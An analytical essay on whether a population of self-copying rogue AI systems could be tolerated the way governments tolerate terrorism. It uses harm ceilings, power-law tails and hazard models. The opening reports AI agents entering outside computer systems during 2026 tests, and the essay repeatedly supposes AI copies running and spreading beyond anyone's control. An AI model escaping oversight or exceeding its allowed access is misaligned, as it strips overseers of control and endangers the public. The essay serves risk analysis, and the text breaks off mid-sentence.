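# Harm ceilings and whether any level of rogue AI could be tolerated

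## How societies tolerate terrorism, and what a harm ceiling is

Most governments that face terrorism do not expect to end it. They arrest plotters, guard likely targets and clear up after the attacks that get through. They can tolerate this because no single attack has come close to destroying a society. Whether people could similarly tolerate AI systems that run and copy themselves outside anyone's control is a newer question, which became practical in 2026. That year, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) from several companies entered outside computer systems during tests, and researchers warned of copies with no central off switch.

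A *rogue AI population* is a set of AI systems and their copies that keep running without the permission or control of any person or organisation. A *lineage* is a group of copies within that population that share goals and weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). These copies tend to act alike, so a lineage counts as one independent source of risk however many machines it runs on.

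An *endemic level* is a roughly steady number of hostile actors that persists because defenders suppress them without eliminating them. A *harm ceiling* is the most damage that a single attack or actor could do, given its means and the defences against it. The two can vary separately, so a country may have many attackers who each do little damage, or very few who could do a great deal. A ceiling stops being useful when it is high enough to include an *unrecoverable loss*, such as human extinction or permanent loss of control over AI, after which society cannot return to managing the threat.

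### Living with a threat

Managed-threat doctrine is a policy of keeping a threat below a chosen level instead of trying to end it. Governments have practised it more often than they have admitted.

In 1971 the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA) was fighting British rule in Northern Ireland with bombs and shootings. At a news conference on 15 December, Reginald Maudling, the British Home Secretary, admitted that he did not think one could speak of eliminating the IRA completely, and said the security forces meant to bring its violence down to "something like an acceptable level". Simon Winchester, who covered the conference for the Guardian, told the BBC radio programme World at One (1971) the same day that army officers had been saying this a week earlier, and that Maudling would not specify the level.

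The unionist politician Ian Paisley answered that no level of violence was acceptable, and the press treated the original remark as a gaffe. British policy followed it anyway, aiming to reduce the violence until most people could go about their daily lives untouched by it. The level that people would accept also changed. In 2010 Hugh Orde, until recently the chief constable in Northern Ireland, suggested that the province might again be at an "acceptable level of violence", though a far lower one than in 1971, and he met much the same anger. Tolerance also depended on who was dying. Political violence killed another 158 people between the peace agreement of 1998 and 2018, mostly in poor neighbourhoods out of public sight, and few of the deaths caused much political trouble.

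*Mowing the Grass* (2013), by Efraim Inbar and Eitan Shamir, describes how Israel fights hostile non-state groups in a conflict that it does not expect to resolve. On this view, force cannot achieve a political settlement, so Israel uses it to wear the groups down. Israel holds back for long periods, then strikes hard to destroy a group's capabilities, and hopes this will also deter the group for a while. The strategy is called "mowing the grass" because it assumes that the groups will recover after each operation. Inbar and Shamir trace the pattern through four operations between 2002 and 2012, in the West Bank, Lebanon and Gaza.

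Hamas's attack on Israel of 7 October 2023 badly damaged the case for this policy. Mona Yacoubian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, wrote in *Why "Mowing the Grass" Won't Work in Iran* that the attack made the policy's longer-term limits "painfully clear". Critics had already objected to the civilian deaths and to the neglect of the conflict's political causes. As CSIS points out, Inbar and Shamir had themselves set Iran apart because of its nuclear ambitions, and had warned that the strategy might become outdated if non-state groups acquired more powerful capabilities. The doctrine therefore works while the harm ceiling stays low, but a government that lets its enemy survive between operations gives that enemy time to raise the ceiling.

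In the United States the idea surfaced in the 2004 presidential campaign, three years after al-Qaeda's hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001 (9/11). John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, told the New York Times Magazine that he wanted to get back to a time when "terrorists are not the focus of our lives, but they're a nuisance". Salon's *The terrorist "nuisance"* (2004) reported that he compared terrorism with prostitution, illegal gambling and organised crime, which the police never end but can stop from growing. President Bush replied that his goal was to defeat terror, not to reduce it to "some acceptable level of nuisance" (quoted in The New York Sun's *Bush Puts Down Kerry as 'Naive' For Terming Terror a 'Nuisance'*). Yet even a hostile column, The New York Sun's *Why John Kerry Scares Me*, conceded that Kerry was right that terrorism could not be eliminated, and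 that Bush had made a similar point that August.

A decade later the official language had changed. Vice President Joe Biden said in October 2014 that the country faced no existential threat, and President Obama repeated the point early in 2015. In *Terrorism poses no existential threat to America. We must stop pretending otherwise* (2015), the political scientist John Mueller and the civil engineer Mark Stewart welcomed this as apparently the first time any US official had dared to say so in public. By then they had spent years working on the number that Maudling would not provide.

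### The acceptable-risk argument

Mueller and Stewart borrow their method from the regulation of reactors, chemical plants and pollution. In *Hardly Existential* (2010), they start with the annual fatality risk, or deaths in an average year divided by the population, and ask what level of risk regulators already accept.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission allows a reactor to add no more than 0.1% to the accident risks its neighbours already face, which is a chance of death of 1 in 2 million a year. Regulators in Britain, Japan and the Australian state of New South Wales set the limit at 1 in 1 million for people who live near hazardous plants. Mueller and Stewart cite the US Supreme Court's 1980 benzene case, which by their account treated a risk of 1 in 40,000 a year as unacceptable. They also cite a review of 132 federal decisions on cancer-causing substances, in which agencies always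 acted when the risk exceeded 1 in 700,000.

They draw a scale from these cases. Risks above 1 in 10,000 a year, or perhaps above 1 in 100,000, are unacceptable. Risks below 1 in 1 million, or 1 in 2 million, are acceptable, and further precautions make sense only if they cost very little. Risks in between are tolerable, but fairly cheap measures to reduce them are worth taking.

Terrorists killed 3,292 people in the United States between 1970 and 2007. That is about 87 a year in a population of some 300 million, or 1 in 3.5 million, well inside the acceptable range. The figure for Great Britain, without Northern Ireland, is 1 in 5.2 million. For the American risk to reach 1 in 100,000, deaths would have to rise thirty-five-fold, which means an attack on the scale of 9/11 every year. In *Terrorism and Bathtubs* (2018) Mueller and Stewart brought the comparison up to date:

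| Cause of death | Place and period | Annual risk per person |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | US, 2014 | 1 in 9,500 |
| Homicide | US, 2014 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Terrorism | Northern Ireland, 1970–2015 | 1 in 52,000 |
| Terrorism | US, 2001 alone | 1 in 101,000 |
| Drowning in a bathtub | US, 2011 | 1 in 725,000 |
| Terrorism | US, 1970–2016 | 1 in 4 million |
| Terrorism | Great Britain, 1970–2016 | 1 in 6.2 million |
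| Terrorism | US, 2002–2016 | 1 in 39 million |

The risk from traffic falls at the unacceptable end of the scale, but nobody bans cars. Mueller and Stewart argue that people accept so much risk because they benefit from driving. Terrorism brings no benefit, yet Northern Ireland lived for decades with a level of risk that would get a chemical plant closed. Its death rate was high, but most attacks killed few people. By Mueller and Stewart's count, only five killed more than ten people, and the worst, the Omagh bombing of 1998, killed 28. The United States had the opposite pattern, and 9/11 and the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 caused 97% of the deaths up to 2007.

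An annual fatality risk combines the number of attackers with the average damage they do, so it doesn't show the harm ceiling. If anything, Northern Ireland's experience suggests that people can get used to a high endemic level of terrorism as long as the ceiling is low.

The other half of the argument concerns money. By 2009 the United States was spending $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before 9/11. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) Mueller and Stewart tested that increase with a standard formula:

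benefit = (probability of a successful attack) × (losses in the attack) × (reduction in risk)

Setting the benefit equal to the cost and rearranging gives the number of attacks that would have to be on the way each year for the spending to break even:

attacks per year = cost ÷ (losses × reduction in risk)

They assume that older security measures and a more alert public already remove half of the risk. They also assume that the new spending removes a further 45 percentage points, which they consider generous. The results below use a cost of $75 billion and a risk reduction of 0.45.

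| Type of attack | Losses | Attacks per year at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| A car bomb like the one that failed in Times Square in 2010 | $100 million | 1,667 |
| The London transport bombings of 2005 | $5 billion | 33 |
| 9/11 | $200 billion | 0.83 |
| A nuclear device in central New York | $5 trillion | 0.033, or one every 30 years |

Mueller and Stewart's later, simpler estimate also suggests that the spending is hard to justify. They assume that spending $115 billion a year stops attacks completely, and find that it would have to prevent 23 London-sized attacks a year to justify its cost.

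Mueller and Stewart's analysis suggests that terrorist attacks are rare largely because there are few terrorists, rather than because security works. They examined the 124 Islamist plots against targets in the United States between 9/11 and the end of 2017. Plotters carried out 27 of them and killed people in ten, for an average of six deaths a year. The authorities stopped the other 97, but most of the people involved were so inept that, if left alone, they might have raised the toll to only 12 a year, or perhaps 18.

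Having few enemies, most of them amateurs, is good for a society, but it also means that its efforts to suppress terrorism have not been tested much. Its experience is therefore rather weak evidence for managed-threat doctrine.

### The attack that the averages leave out

In April 2010 the security specialist Bruce Schneier posted extracts from the argument on his blog, in *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1*. The first commenter objected that if terrorists killed a million Americans with a nuclear device, the risk for that year would be 1 in 300. Another reader pointed out that the average was unstable, since doubling the period to cover 1933 to 2007 roughly halves it. Average traffic risk is not this sensitive to a single event or to the period chosen. The American terrorism average is, because it depends mostly on how often something like 9/11 happens, and there has been only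 one such attack.

Mueller and Stewart have several replies, some better than others. One is that predictions of nuclear terrorism have failed. The political scientist Graham Allison wrote in 2004 that a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was more likely than not. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city, by terrorism or otherwise, at 20% a year. Mueller and Stewart note that both deadlines have passed, and that no group is known to have come close to getting a bomb. They wrote in 2015 that al-Qaeda's entire research budget for weapons of mass destruction in 2001 was under $4,000.

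If the true chance of an explosion were 20% a year, the probability of eleven years without one would have been only 9%, so those years count heavily against Garwin's forecast. If the chance were 1% a year, the probability would have been 90%, so we learn almost nothing about such low forecasts from the same eleven years. This evidence also covers only bombs. The toll from a contagious disease depends on how far the infection spreads after the attack.

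Mueller and Stewart's answer on cost is stronger. Vice President Dick Cheney held in 2001 that if there was even a one percent chance that al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapon, the government had to act as if it did. Mueller and Stewart reply that the break-even figure is a 3.3% chance every year of a successful detonation in a crowded city, and that possession alone is not enough. Anyone who believes the risk is that high should spend the money on preventing nuclear terrorism, since general protection against small bombings would do little about it. Mueller and Stewart also quote Schneier's complaint that worst-case thinking covers only half of the cost-benefit equation and can support any position or its opposite.

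The last reply concerns how the sizes of attacks are distributed. Terrorism has what critics call a fat or heavy tail, meaning that very large events are rare but far more common than a bell curve allows. Mueller and Stewart say that tornadoes are uneven too, with death tolls that vary up to twenty-fold from year to year, and that analysts manage perfectly well. But tornadoes killed about 100 Americans a year between 2008 and 2017, and nobody expects one to kill a million. The comparison helps only if terrorism also has a ceiling, which is the point in dispute.

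This arithmetic also assumes that some people survive the loss. Mueller and Stewart value a human life at $7.5 million. If the loss were the death of all 330 million Americans, the 2011 formula would justify the extra $75 billion a year once the annual chance exceeded roughly 1 in 15,000. The regulators' scale is stricter. When an event kills everyone, each person's yearly risk equals the yearly chance of the event, so an acceptable chance would have to be below 1 in 1 million. Even a record of five hundred years could not show that a risk was that small. Mueller and Stewart had no reason to do these calculations, since no terrorist group has come near causing such a loss, but they are hard to avoid when assessing rogue AI.

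### The argument to be tested

The case for living with terrorism comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Residual attacks continue. Suppression leaves some attackers in place, at a roughly steady level.
2. Each attack has a limit. Even the worst falls far short of an unrecoverable loss.
3. Society recovers between attacks and meets the next one with its defences in working order.
4. So suppression suffices, and nobody has to eliminate the attackers.

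Rogue AI might break any of the three premises. The first depends heavily on how slowly human groups recruit and train. Mueller and Stewart report that estimates of al-Qaeda's core, years after 9/11, ranged from fewer than 150 people to a little over 500. Software can copy itself much faster than such groups can grow, and researchers have begun to test how well AI models do it. If hostile systems copy themselves faster than people can remove them, their number keeps rising and never settles at an endemic level.

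Recovery, the third premise, takes time and working institutions. It fails if attacks arrive faster than people can repair the damage, or if the attackers come out of each round stronger than the defenders. Inbar and Shamir's condition for their own strategy applies here almost unchanged.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, though. A society can survive a growing number of small attacks for quite a while, with losses, but it cannot survive one attack that destroys it. An AI system might help make a biological weapon, disable infrastructure that millions of people depend on, or design more capable successors that do the same, and it is not obvious that the harm from any of these has a ceiling short of an unrecoverable loss. Lineages add a difficulty that terrorism hardly has, because ten thousand copies with the same goals may all act within the same hour. A limit on the damage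 one copy can do therefore gives little protection unless there is also a limit for the whole lineage.

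## Theory: when a steady number of attackers is a tolerable risk

A steady number of hostile actors does damage that society can repair, but each year they may also cause a loss that it cannot. The two kinds of harm need separate calculations. A yearly average describes the repairable damage well enough, but it is a poor guide to an unrecoverable loss, which happens at most once and leaves no later years to balance it.

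### Average harm and the ceiling

Repairable damage starts from a simple product:

expected yearly harm = attacks per year × mean harm per attack

If suppression halves the number of attacks and the mean harm per attack stays the same, expected damage also halves, and a government can decide how much further reduction to pay for. But if harm per attack has a heavy-tailed distribution, the mean may depend almost entirely on the harm ceiling.

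If attack sizes follow a power law, the frequency of attacks that kill x people is proportional to x^(−α). These attacks can be grouped by deaths into bands of 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on. Each band is ten times as wide as the one below it, but attacks ten times as large are 10^α times as rare, so the band holds 10^(1−α) times as many attacks. Those attacks do ten times as much harm on average, so the band contributes 10^(2−α) times as much harm in total as the one below it.

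Here is what that does to the mean number of deaths per attack, if the smallest attack kills one person:

| Exponent α | Harm in each band, relative to the band below | Mean with a ceiling of 1,000 deaths | Ceiling of 1 million | Ceiling of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| 1.5 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | 32,000 |

At an exponent of 2.4, the ceiling hardly affects the mean, because large attacks are too rare to add much. At 2, all bands add equally to the mean, which rises slowly as the ceiling rises. At 1.5, the mean is the square root of the ceiling. Lowering the ceiling from 1 million deaths to 10,000 would cut expected harm by 90%, as much as removing nine attackers in ten. At 2.4, the same change would cut it by about 2%. Researchers have measured exponents near 2.4 for terrorist attacks and below 2 for epidemics, so a policy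 of holding down the number of attackers suits bombs much better than contagious diseases.

A low exponent also makes past experience misleading. With α at 1.5 and a ceiling of 1 million, only about one attack in 460 kills more than 100,000 people, but these attacks cause 68% of all deaths. After 100 attacks, a society would still have an 80% chance of never having seen one that large. Even with careful calculations, it would probably estimate the mean death toll per attack at less than a third of its true value.

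### Wars, and a ceiling that nobody has reached

Wars pose the same problem on a larger scale. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, analysed 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Converted from their convention, the exponent α they found is 1.63 to 1.67. At that value, wars in each tenfold size band add more than twice as many expected deaths as wars in the band below. If that pattern continued without limit, the mean number of deaths per war would be infinite and a war would sooner or later kill everyone.

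It cannot continue without limit, because no war can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb therefore set the ceiling at the world population, then 7.2 billion. The standard tools for heavy tails assume that there is no ceiling, so they first stretched the scale:

φ(Y) = L − H × ln[(H − Y) ÷ (H − L)]

Y is the number of deaths in a war, L is the smallest death toll counted, and H is the ceiling. For most wars, Y is far smaller than H, so φ(Y) nearly equals Y. As Y approaches H, φ(Y) goes to infinity. The method fits a power-law tail to the values of φ(Y), then converts the result back to actual deaths.

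This gave them what they call the shadow mean, the average that the fitted tail implies when wars that have not happened yet are included. They scaled past death tolls to the 2015 population and looked at wars that killed more than 145,000 people on that scale. The recorded wars above that cut-off killed an average of 17.7 million people, and the shadow mean was 36.9 million. With other cut-offs, the shadow mean was between 1.9 and 2.9 times the recorded average.

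Casualty figures for ancient wars are unreliable. China's An Lushan rebellion in the eighth century may have killed 13 million people or a tenth of that. To test whether such errors affected their results, Cirillo and Taleb ran 100,000 trials, each randomly deleting up to a tenth of the larger wars. In more than 99% of the trials, the tail stayed heavy enough to imply an infinite mean. Historians may also count a century of separate campaigns as one war. A version of the analysis in Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) splits any conflict longer than 25 years and still shows no decline in the risk of war.

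The ceiling is the weaker point. By Cirillo and Taleb's count, no conflict has killed more than 19% of the world's people, and the worst was the war of China's Three Kingdoms in the third century. Records of wars up to that level can't show whether the tail stops at 7.2 billion deaths, at 2 billion, or not at all. Cirillo and Taleb took their ceiling from a population count, and most of the deaths they add to the recorded average come from wars larger than any in history. If something halts wars well short of that ceiling, the shadow mean is too high, but the data can't show whether anything does.

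We also learn little from quiet periods. Wars that killed at least 5 million people have been about 93 years apart on average, with wide variation, so Cirillo and Taleb draw no conclusions from the decades since the last one.

The same goes for any attacker whose worst attack has not happened yet. A list of past attacks will look much the same whether or not there is a ceiling on the harm, so evidence for a ceiling has to come from knowing what the attacker could physically do and what would stop it.

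### The chance of an unrecoverable loss

Let N be the number of independent lineages in a rogue AI population, and q the chance per year that any one of them causes an unrecoverable loss. One lineage gets through a year without doing so with probability 1 − q. All of them get through T years with probability (1 − q)^(NT), which for small q is very nearly

probability of survival = exp(−NqT)

The product Nq is the hazard, the chance per year of an unrecoverable loss.

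If people will accept a 1% chance of losing everything over 50 years, NqT can be at most about 0.01, and the hazard at most 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000 a year. With ten lineages, each could have a yearly chance of up to 1 in 50,000. With 1,000 lineages, the limit for each falls to 1 in 5 million. Lineages will differ, so the hazard is the sum of their separate chances, and a single lineage with a chance of 1 in 5,000 reaches the limit even if the other 999 are harmless.

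A 1% limit is also lax, since it allows a hazard 200 times what the regulators' scale would accept. Even so, no plausible record could confirm that a population met it. If nothing had gone wrong in 50 years, the true hazard might still be as high as 6% a year, since a hazard that high would have a 5% chance of producing such a record. Ruling out a hazard above 0.02% a year with the same confidence would take about 15,000 years with nothing going wrong.

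*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) applies this model to biotechnology. It examines whether civilisations elsewhere in the galaxy might destroy themselves once thousands of individuals have the means, which could explain why we haven't heard from any. It cites an earlier model by Cooper, in which each of 10 billion people has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. Those inputs imply about a thousand releases in the first year.

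*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses more modest numbers. If 180,000 people know enough genetics to make a civilisation-ending plague, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, civilisation's median lifespan is 3.8 years. If the work also requires a lot of money, so that only 2,755 actors could do it, the median rises to 251 years.

The one-in-a-million chance is a guess, and the results depend on it. Someone might object that such a plague is impossible to make, in which case q is zero and N can be as large as you like. A harm ceiling that really does fall short of an unrecoverable loss likewise sets q to zero in the model, so managed-threat doctrine holds. If the ceiling is only *probably* low enough, q is small but positive, and the number of attackers matters a great deal.

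### When the danger changes from year to year

So far q has been constant, but for software it will probably change, because a hostile system may gain better methods, more computers or more capable successors, while defenders patch weaknesses and improve their defences.

If q doubles every year for ten years, the total hazard over the decade is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 times the first year's. If it halves every year, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … and never exceeds twice the first year's, however long the population survives. The difference shows in how much danger people could accept at the start while keeping the overall risk within 1%:

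| Yearly hazard | Total, relative to the first year | Highest acceptable hazard in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Constant for 50 years | 50 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Doubles yearly for ten years | 1,023 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Halves yearly, indefinitely | less than 2 | 1 in 200 |

The acceptable starting hazard is about 500 times higher in the halving case than in the doubling case. The current danger from a rogue AI population is therefore a rather weak guide to whether to tolerate it. Whether the hazard is rising or falling matters more, and that is hard to detect while it is happening. In the doubling case, half of the decade's hazard falls in the tenth year, and a government that reviewed its policy after five years would have faced only 3% of the total.

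Doubling also rules out a steady endemic level, because defenders have to halve the number of lineages every year to keep the hazard constant while q doubles. If they start with 1,000 lineages, they need to be down to about one after ten years, and by then they have effectively eliminated the population.

### Ten thousand copies, one decision

All of these sums use the number of lineages. Anyone who could observe a rogue AI population would find it easier to count copies, but the number of copies behaves quite differently.

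Suppose 10,000 copies of an AI each have a 1% chance of attacking in a given year. If they decide independently, about 100 attack every year, and the total is nearly always between 70 and 130. Defenders who can handle 200 attacks a year are safe. Now suppose the copies share weights and goals and, in the extreme case, always make the same choice. The average is still 100 attacks a year, but about 99 years out of 100 have no attacks, and in the other year all 10,000 copies attack together. The defenders would have a 60% chance of seeing no attacks in 50 years, and might well conclude that the copies were harmless.

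Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, explain this using the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many small independent effects roughly follows a bell curve. When the effects depend on one another, the theorem no longer applies and large totals become much more likely. They give the example of the Irish potato famine, where farmers had planted a single variety over large areas, so one disease could destroy the crop everywhere.

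Shared weights can raise or lower the risk, depending on how much harm one copy can do (the harm ceiling). If a single copy could cause an unrecoverable loss, 10,000 identical copies are safer than 10,000 different ones, because identical copies behave alike and so give one chance of the loss rather than 10,000. If the loss takes thousands of copies acting together, identical copies are far more dangerous, because independent copies would almost never act together in such numbers.

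Real copies will fall somewhere between these cases. They work on different tasks with different information, and further training could split a lineage in two. But lineages from different developers may resemble one another if their training was similar. The number of copies within a lineage also matters, because a larger lineage has more computers and q presumably rises with its resources. Removing copies therefore still reduces the hazard, though not necessarily in proportion to the number removed.

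### When nobody knows how heavy the tail is

The hazard model needs a value for q. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman asked what a society should do when it has no good estimate of its worst case. His conclusion is now known as the dismal theorem.

The argument starts with an ordinary bell curve of unknown width. People estimate the width from a limited number of observations, so they must allow for the possibility that it is much greater than their estimate. Averaging over all possible widths gives a distribution with a heavier tail than any of the individual bell curves. Weitzman combined this with a standard assumption in economics, that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together, these make the expected value of an extra unit infinite. Society should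 then give up almost anything to protect itself against the worst outcomes, however unlikely, and cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer.

For climate change, Weitzman assumed a 5% chance that warming would eventually exceed 10°C and a 1% chance that it would exceed 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude", but the theorem does not depend on them. To get a finite answer, he limited how bad the loss could be, using something like the value that regulators place on a human life, but for civilisation as a whole. The results depend heavily on that limit.

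William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, and he developed the argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). His best example is an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. On Weitzman's assumptions, they should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Since nobody would, Nordhaus concludes that near-zero consumption must be extremely bad but not infinitely bad. The theorem also fails if the harm itself has a limit. For climate, he argued that 400,000 years of data from an Antarctic ice core rule out warming of more than about 12°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide.

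To measure how heavy the tail of real disasters is, Nordhaus also collected output per person for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and counted ten-year declines. Output fell by at least 15% in 11% of the periods, and by more than half in 1.1%. If we measure each disaster by the ratio of output before the decline to output after it, α is about 5.2, or 3.4 for falls of more than 70%. For a tail in the middle of that range, he calculated that the theorem would hold only if people were more averse to risk than economists normally find them.

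These data measure how far economies fall when recovery is possible, so they are less comforting for the present question than for his. Every country in the sample had other countries that could trade with it, send aid and take in refugees, and somebody survived every disaster to record it in national accounts.

Nordhaus has the stronger argument about the theorem itself. The number of people who could die is finite, so the expected loss is also finite unless their lives have infinite value. But he distinguishes *strong tail dominance*, where the best policy keeps changing no matter how far into the tail the analyst looks, from a weaker kind, where the best policy settles but the tail still has a large effect on it. The power-law table above is an example of the weaker kind, because at α = 1.5 the mean is finite but the ceiling still determines it.

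A finite loss can still be very large. At $7.5 million a life, the figure Mueller and Stewart use, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $60 quadrillion. A hazard of 0.0002 a year then means an expected loss of $12 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of world output, before counting anyone not yet born. So a rogue AI population that met the 1% limit would still be worth an enormous effort to remove. Nordhaus, who listed "robotic enslavement" among the exotic tail events that deserve attention, adds that if no policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, they should not affect the choice of policy, however bad they are. The $12 trillion is therefore a reason to act only if people can do something to lower the hazard.

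### Precaution, and the risks of precaution

Taleb and colleagues reject even this kind of calculation. They define ruin as an unrecoverable loss, like that of a gambler who has no money left to bet. Someone who repeatedly takes a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, judging it reasonable each time, has a one in two chance of being ruined within about 6,900 bets, and the chance keeps rising towards certainty with further bets. They also hold that ruin does infinite harm because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. They therefore require anyone who proposes an action with a suspected risk of global ruin to show first that it is safe.

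They apply the rule only to harm that can spread across the whole system. They exempt nuclear power in small amounts because an accident does local damage, but not genetically modified crops, which can spread and cross-breed.

An endemic level of rogue AI closely resembles the gambler's case, because a steady hazard repeats the same bet every year. But a risk of ruin does not always make ruin inevitable. If the hazard halves each year, the total risk stays below twice the first year's and may never come near certainty. Even a steady hazard of 1 in 5,000 a year takes nearly 3,500 years to reach an even chance of ruin, which leaves plenty of time to change the policy.

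A worse problem with the appeal to infinite cost is that if every available option carries some chance of ruin, they all have infinite expected cost and the rule cannot rank them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar objection to strong precaution in general in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He argued that it "leads in no direction at all", because regulation creates risks as well as removing them. Slow approval of new drugs protects patients from bad medicines, but some patients die waiting for good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead to more coal being burned. Strict limits on arsenic in public water can force small water companies to close, and their customers then dig private wells with more arsenic than the public supply had.

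Taleb and colleagues answer that Sunstein fails to separate local harm from global ruin. This is a fair criticism of his examples, since none of them could end civilisation. But the distinction doesn't help when the remedy might also be ruinous, and they seem to accept this. They warn that measures against a threat of ruin may introduce new systemic risks, and they prefer to stop the activity that creates the threat, or to put up barriers that keep damage from spreading. Their argument strongly supports preventing a population of rogue AIs from arising, but it gives much less support to a worldwide campaign to destroy one that already exists.

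Sunstein's later work leaves more room for precaution. The essay *‘We simply do not know’* discusses cases, such as AI, in which people can name the possible outcomes but cannot give them probabilities. One possible rule for such cases is *maximin*, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls thought it reasonable under three conditions: nobody can estimate the probabilities, the chooser cares little for gains above what the safe option guarantees, and the other options could end in something unacceptable. Sunstein objects that the second condition rarely holds. Eliminating the worst cases of AI, for example, would also eliminate very large gains in health, safety and income. In *Maximin* (2020) he calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, but attractive in some circumstances, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

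His objection is weaker for rogue AI than for AI in general. People gain a great deal from systems they control, but little or nothing from copies that run without anyone's permission. They would lose whatever a campaign to eliminate the copies disrupts or destroys, which could be considerable if the copies run on machines that hospitals and banks also use.

The hazard model can represent this disagreement if it includes the risk of elimination. Let r be the one-off chance that an elimination campaign causes an unrecoverable loss. A successful campaign is the safer choice when r is less than the total hazard people would otherwise face. Suppose r is 0.005 and the hazard this year is 0.0002. If the hazard stays constant, elimination is safer for any rogue AI population that would otherwise last more than 25 years. If the hazard doubles every year, the total exceeds r within five years. If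 it halves every year, the total never exceeds 0.0004, so the campaign is the greater danger. If the campaign fails, people have taken its risk and still face the surviving copies.

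## The record of terrorist attacks: how large they get and what has limited them

Terrorism offers the longest record of what hostile groups do when governments suppress but don't eliminate them. Researchers have logged tens of thousands of attacks since 1968, and they can use the death tolls to measure how quickly attacks become rarer as they get larger. That rate determines whether limiting the number of attackers also limits the harm. It can't explain why the largest attacks weren't larger, so the histories of a few ambitious attackers are more useful for that question.

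### Measuring the tail

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) uses a database of 28,445 attacks between 1968 and June 2006 from the US National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism (MIPT). Each entry is an attack on one target in one city on one day, so 9/11 appears three times. Of these attacks, 9,101 were fatal, killing an average of 4.35 people each. The deadliest, in New York on 9/11, killed 2,749.

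A power law normally describes only the larger attacks, so Clauset and colleagues had to find out where the tail begins. For each possible cut-off, they took the attacks at or above it and found the exponent α that made those death tolls most probable. A good approximation is

α = 1 + n ÷ [ln(x₁/m) + ln(x₂/m) + … + ln(xₙ/m)]

where m is the cut-off, n is the number of attacks that reach it, and x₁ to xₙ are their death tolls. They then kept the cut-off at which the fitted curve lay closest to the real one. The result was an exponent of 2.38, with a standard error of 0.06, for the 547 attacks that killed at least 12 people. At that value, raising the death toll tenfold makes attacks of at least that size about 24 times rarer.

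An earlier paper, Clauset and Young's *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism* (2005), had put the exponent close to 2. The difference matters, because at 2 the mean still depends on the harm ceiling and at 2.4 it hardly does. Clauset and Young often counted injuries together with deaths, and it would be natural to blame that. But their exponent was 2.17 for deaths and injuries combined and 2.21 for deaths alone, so the injuries explain very little. The cut-off explains more. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, later repeated the fit with data up to 2007, and also tried a second collection, the Global Terrorism Database. The exponents for deaths alone line up like this:

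| Analysis | Attacks | Smallest death toll in the fit | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset and Young | Before 1998 | 1 | 1.92 |
| Clauset and Young | 1998–2004 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Clauset and Young | 1968–2004 | 8 | 2.21 |
| Clauset and Woodard | 1968–2007 | 10 | 2.40 |
| Clauset and colleagues | 1968–2006 | 12 | 2.38 |
| Clauset and Woodard, second database | 1970–2007 | 39 | 2.91 |

The exponent tends to be higher when a fit leaves out more small attacks. Missing data also affected the exponent. Before 1998, the MIPT database covered mainly international attacks, where attacker and target came from different countries, and a larger share of these attacks are large. After the database added domestic attacks, the exponent for a typical two-year period rose from about 2 to about 2.5.

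An exponent (α) between 2 and 3 gives a finite mean but an infinite variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so each tenfold band of attack sizes adds 10^(3−α) times as much to it as the band below. With an exponent of 2.4, each band adds about four times as much as the last, and the variance keeps growing as long as there are larger bands to add. By a rough calculation from Clauset and colleagues' figures, the attack on New York accounts for 7% of the deaths and 83% of the variance. The average of such data is usable, though it settles slowly as attacks are added, but the variance is a poor guide to how bad the next attack could be.

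### How surprising 9/11 was

The New York attack killed more than five times as many people as the next deadliest in the MIPT data, a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007 that killed about 500. To test whether the New York attack was an outlier, Clauset and Woodard removed it from the data, fitted the tail of the distribution to the remaining attacks, and calculated the chance of at least one attack that large between 1968 and 2007.

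A simple version of the calculation starts with the 994 attacks, out of 13,274 deadly ones, that killed at least ten people. With an exponent of 2.4, the chance that a given one of these attacks kills 2,749 or more is (2,749 ÷ 10)^(−1.4), or about 1 in 2,600. The chance of at least one attack that large among the 994 is therefore 32%.

Because the exponent is uncertain, they repeated the fit on 10,000 resampled versions of the data, each drawn at random from the real attacks with repeats allowed. This put the chance of an attack at least as large as 9/11 at 30%, or 35% when the cut-off could also vary, with a 90% range of 18% to 67%. Two other curves, whose tails eventually fall faster than a power law, gave 19% and 11%. The data aren't enough to show which curve is right, but an attack that large was not extremely unlikely under any of them.

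They then forecast the chance of another such attack, anywhere in the world, between 2012 and 2021:

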